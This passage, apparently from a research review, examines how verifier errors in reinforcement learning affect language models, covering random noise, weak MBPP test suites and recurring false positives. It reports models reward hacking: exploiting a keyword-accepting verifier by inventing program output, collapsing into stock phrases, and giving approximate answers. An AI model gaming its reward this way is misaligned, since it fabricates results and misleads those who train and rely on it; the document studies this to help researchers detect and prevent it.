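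Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₁ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small model judge. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the judge overturns one of 6 sampled rejections. That suggests about 10 false negatives among the 60, so ρ₁ is roughly 10 of 50 correct answers, or 20%. If the judge wrongly accepts answers, the estimate is too high.

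Both corrections only shift and rescale the observed reward. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward already pushes the model in the right direction on average, so the corrections can help only in other ways, such as by changing the size of the updates or the weight of each task. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers written in certain formats. With real verifiers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. In a separate study that used the model's own mistakes as reference answers, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

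Correcting the verdicts is a simpler alternative. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model rechecked every answer that the rules had rejected. This raised the trained model's average score from 51.82 to 54.46 and made each training step take 6% longer.

### Random errors on short Python tasks

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on another 90 with clean rewards. Its average reward, mostly the share of tests passed, was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training without noise.

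Inverting 5% to 20% of groups lowered the result by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The loss was 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much larger at 40% and above. These averages come from three to six runs per setting, and the intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The experiment therefore shows that the model can still learn a great deal despite the noise, but it doesn't establish that noise below some threshold is harmless.

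The comparison between kinds of noise matters more for real verifiers. The table gives the average reward at the end of training when 10% of the results were wrong in different ways:

| What the trainer inverts together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a task | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all rollouts of a task | 0.881 | 0.869 |
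| All test results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test result for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group barely lowered the first model's performance, while errors in single rollouts lowered it by 2 to 3 points. The second model lost up to 5 points. Most of the settings with shared tests or single rollouts had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern matches how advantages are calculated. Real verifiers probably fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which errors within groups of eight had a correlation of 0.53, though some of that correlation may reflect task difficulty.

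Most real faults also differ from this noise because they repeat. If a weak test gives a program the wrong reward, it does so every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up, so a program that got a wrong reward once would probably get the right one next time.

They also replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model peaked at 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so the smaller one's problem was probably that it also accepted incorrect ones. Each judge had only one run.

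### Errors that recur whenever the same kind of answer appears

An error that depends on the content of an answer gives the model something to learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on generated sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answers were known exactly, so the researchers could inject an error into the verifier and still track true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps with four rollouts per sum. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct on new sums:

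| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
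| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors and the recurring false negatives mostly delayed learning. The recurring false positives either stopped learning early or destroyed abilities the model already had. The pattern was the same in three runs with different random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

False negatives were less harmful because the model could avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects all answers to one type of task, the model can't avoid the false negatives and can learn nothing from those tasks.

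With the 10% tolerance, the model soon learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost everything, all four rollouts in most groups had the same reward, and learning stalled.

Some false positives were worse than others because, when the verifier rewarded a keyword regardless of the answer, training also reinforced the behavior that came with the keyword. The model trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of an answer and then did the arithmetic properly, whereas the model trained with "python" wrote a short program, couldn't run it, and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

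This also shows a limit of the theory of random errors. The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so J could not have been negative at any point in training, yet accuracy collapsed. J averages over wrong answers, but the ones containing "python" earned as much as correct answers, and the model could produce them far more reliably.

Egashira and colleagues measure the tendency with a quantity called conditional advantage. For a phrase t, it is the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain it:

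$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

where S_t is the set of those rollouts and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct, so that the true advantages are +1 and −1. If a phrase appears in one correct and two wrong rollouts, C(t) = (1 − 1 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.33.

They then trained OLMo once for each of several dozen three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. These four examples show how the outcome depends on both the conditional advantage and how often the phrase appeared at the start:

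| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The last two phrases were almost equally strong signs of a wrong answer, but only the frequent one led to collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase disappeared before it became common. The two phrases that tended to accompany correct answers led to plateaus.

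Reducing the verifier's error rate can lower the model's final accuracy. When the researchers kept only half of the tolerance interval, the verifier accepted approximate answers on just one side of the right number. It therefore accepted fewer wrong answers, but the model's final accuracy was lower, probably because the rewards now pushed it to overestimate or underestimate.

### When a recurring error fires only some of the time

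In Egashira and colleagues' main experiments, the verifier accepted every wrong answer that contained the keyword "python". They also tried verifiers that accepted such answers only 80% or 50% of the time. At 80%, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped using the keyword and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

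A likely explanation is that training favors whichever earns more reward, the shortcut or solving the sums. If a wrong answer is rewarded half of the time, it earns 0.5 on average, so solving the sums earns more once the model gets more than half of them right. If it is rewarded 80% of the time, the model has to get more than 80% right, and if the shortcut always works, no honest method can earn more.

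Making a sandbox deterministic can make a reward error easier to exploit. Suppose that a test accepts a certain kind of incorrect program on half of its runs, depending on the iteration order of a set. Fixing the hash seed makes the verdict repeatable, but the test may then accept the program every time. Determinism is still worthwhile because repeatable errors are easier to find, but someone has to look for them.

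Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the keyword and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Weak tests compared with stronger tests

These injected errors are artificial, whereas a weak test suite accepts particular wrong programs on particular tasks. Rajan audited how common such gaps are but didn't train a model on them. Zhang (2026) ran that training experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and preregistered it, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

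One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks in ten runs. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other five replaced them with about 105 generated tests per task. The models from both sets of runs were then graded on 292 other tasks, also using extra tests.

After 400 steps, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests. With 95% confidence, their true lead was at most 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points during training, but this barely affected the results on new tasks.

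However, training helped only a little in either case. Scores on new MBPP tasks rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points, and scores on the other benchmark rose by 1.6 to 1.7. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average improvement, so the result does not rule out a loss that would matter in a run with larger gains.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About half (47.6%) were truly wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used inputs the task didn't permit, assumed an unstated convention, or hit a resource limit. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. These figures depend on judgement, and the 47.6% fell from 69% as Zhang refined his rules. They also mean the stronger tests were far from perfect, which may have narrowed the gap between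 the two sets of runs.

### Finding the weak tests before training

Zhang could predict quite well where false positives would appear. Before training, he drew 16 programs per task from the model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If 12 programs pass the original tests and 3 of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.25.

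The ranking of tasks by leakiness closely matched their ranking by false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). On tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of all false positives. The audit is therefore an efficient way to decide which tests to fix first if a stronger suite exists to compare against, but it doesn't predict how much harm the errors will do.

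The share of rewarded programs that were false positives also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without causing new ones. Zhang again found no increase in 800-step runs with the two other models, although the test for one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise.

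Part of the reason is that when a wrong program and a correct one in the same group both pass, the update doesn't favour the wrong one. The update reinforces only wrong programs when no correct program passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups where any program passed.

### Why some errors are harmless and others ruinous

A wrong program that passes a weak MBPP test usually earns a reward on that task only. The word "python" could earn a reward on every sum, so each false reward made the model more likely to use it on the other sums too. This difference probably explains why a steady 15% of false positives did little harm in Zhang's runs, while a keyword that was rare at first destroyed Egashira and colleagues' models. It may also help explain why Yao and colleagues' model learned so much from unfiltered command-line tasks.

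Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their 58 studies. They argue that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Their examples of severe damage mostly involve model judges. One judge accepted answers that opened with stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". But reward and true performance also diverged from about step 250 with a rule-based checker for logic puzzles.

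Whether a model finds such an error depends partly on chance and on its existing habits. With another judge, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier had no effect on a model that never wrote the word during training. A dangerous verifier can therefore look safe when tested with only one model or one random seed.

Wrong reference answers are an intermediate case. The same error recurs each time the model attempts the task, but the model can't exploit it on other tasks. In a study that replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers, the drop in average score across five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

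Even random errors can do more than slow training down. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was 0.4. In other experiments with a fixed training budget and a drift penalty, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Part of that drop may have come from the training set-up, which lacked the usual limit on how much an update can change the model.

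The evidence also covers a narrow range of conditions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short programs. A larger model trained for longer might find a pattern in weak tests that these models missed.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. These rates were not measured during training, but they are a good reason to repeat an audit like Zhang's on answers from later in the run.

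### Gains from random rewards

All these results depend on benchmarks to show whether a model has learned something, but benchmarks can be misleading. In a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so J is zero and the theory predicts no systematic improvement.

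The gains mostly disappeared elsewhere. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's own gains largely vanished on the 2025 edition of the AIME contest, which took place after its release. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Existing habits.** The limit on update size (clipping) may amplify whatever the model already tends to do, and this model often does well by writing its reasoning as code.
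- **Memorised questions.** Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Strong models in general.** A later study argued that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family too.

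Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whatever the explanation, a trainer who tested a useless verifier on this model and benchmark would see about three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards produce and could conclude that the verifier was nearly good enough.

A run with random rewards guards against this mistake, because only improvement beyond that baseline should be attributed to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a run that rewards only the correct format, at least two model families, and test questions newer than the model. Egashira and colleagues generated new sums for every test, so their results are fairly safe on the last point. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, inverting half of the groups comes close to a random-reward baseline, and the model did much worse than with 20% inverted. This baseline is imperfect because the trainer still penalised answers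 without a code block, so the model could keep learning the format.
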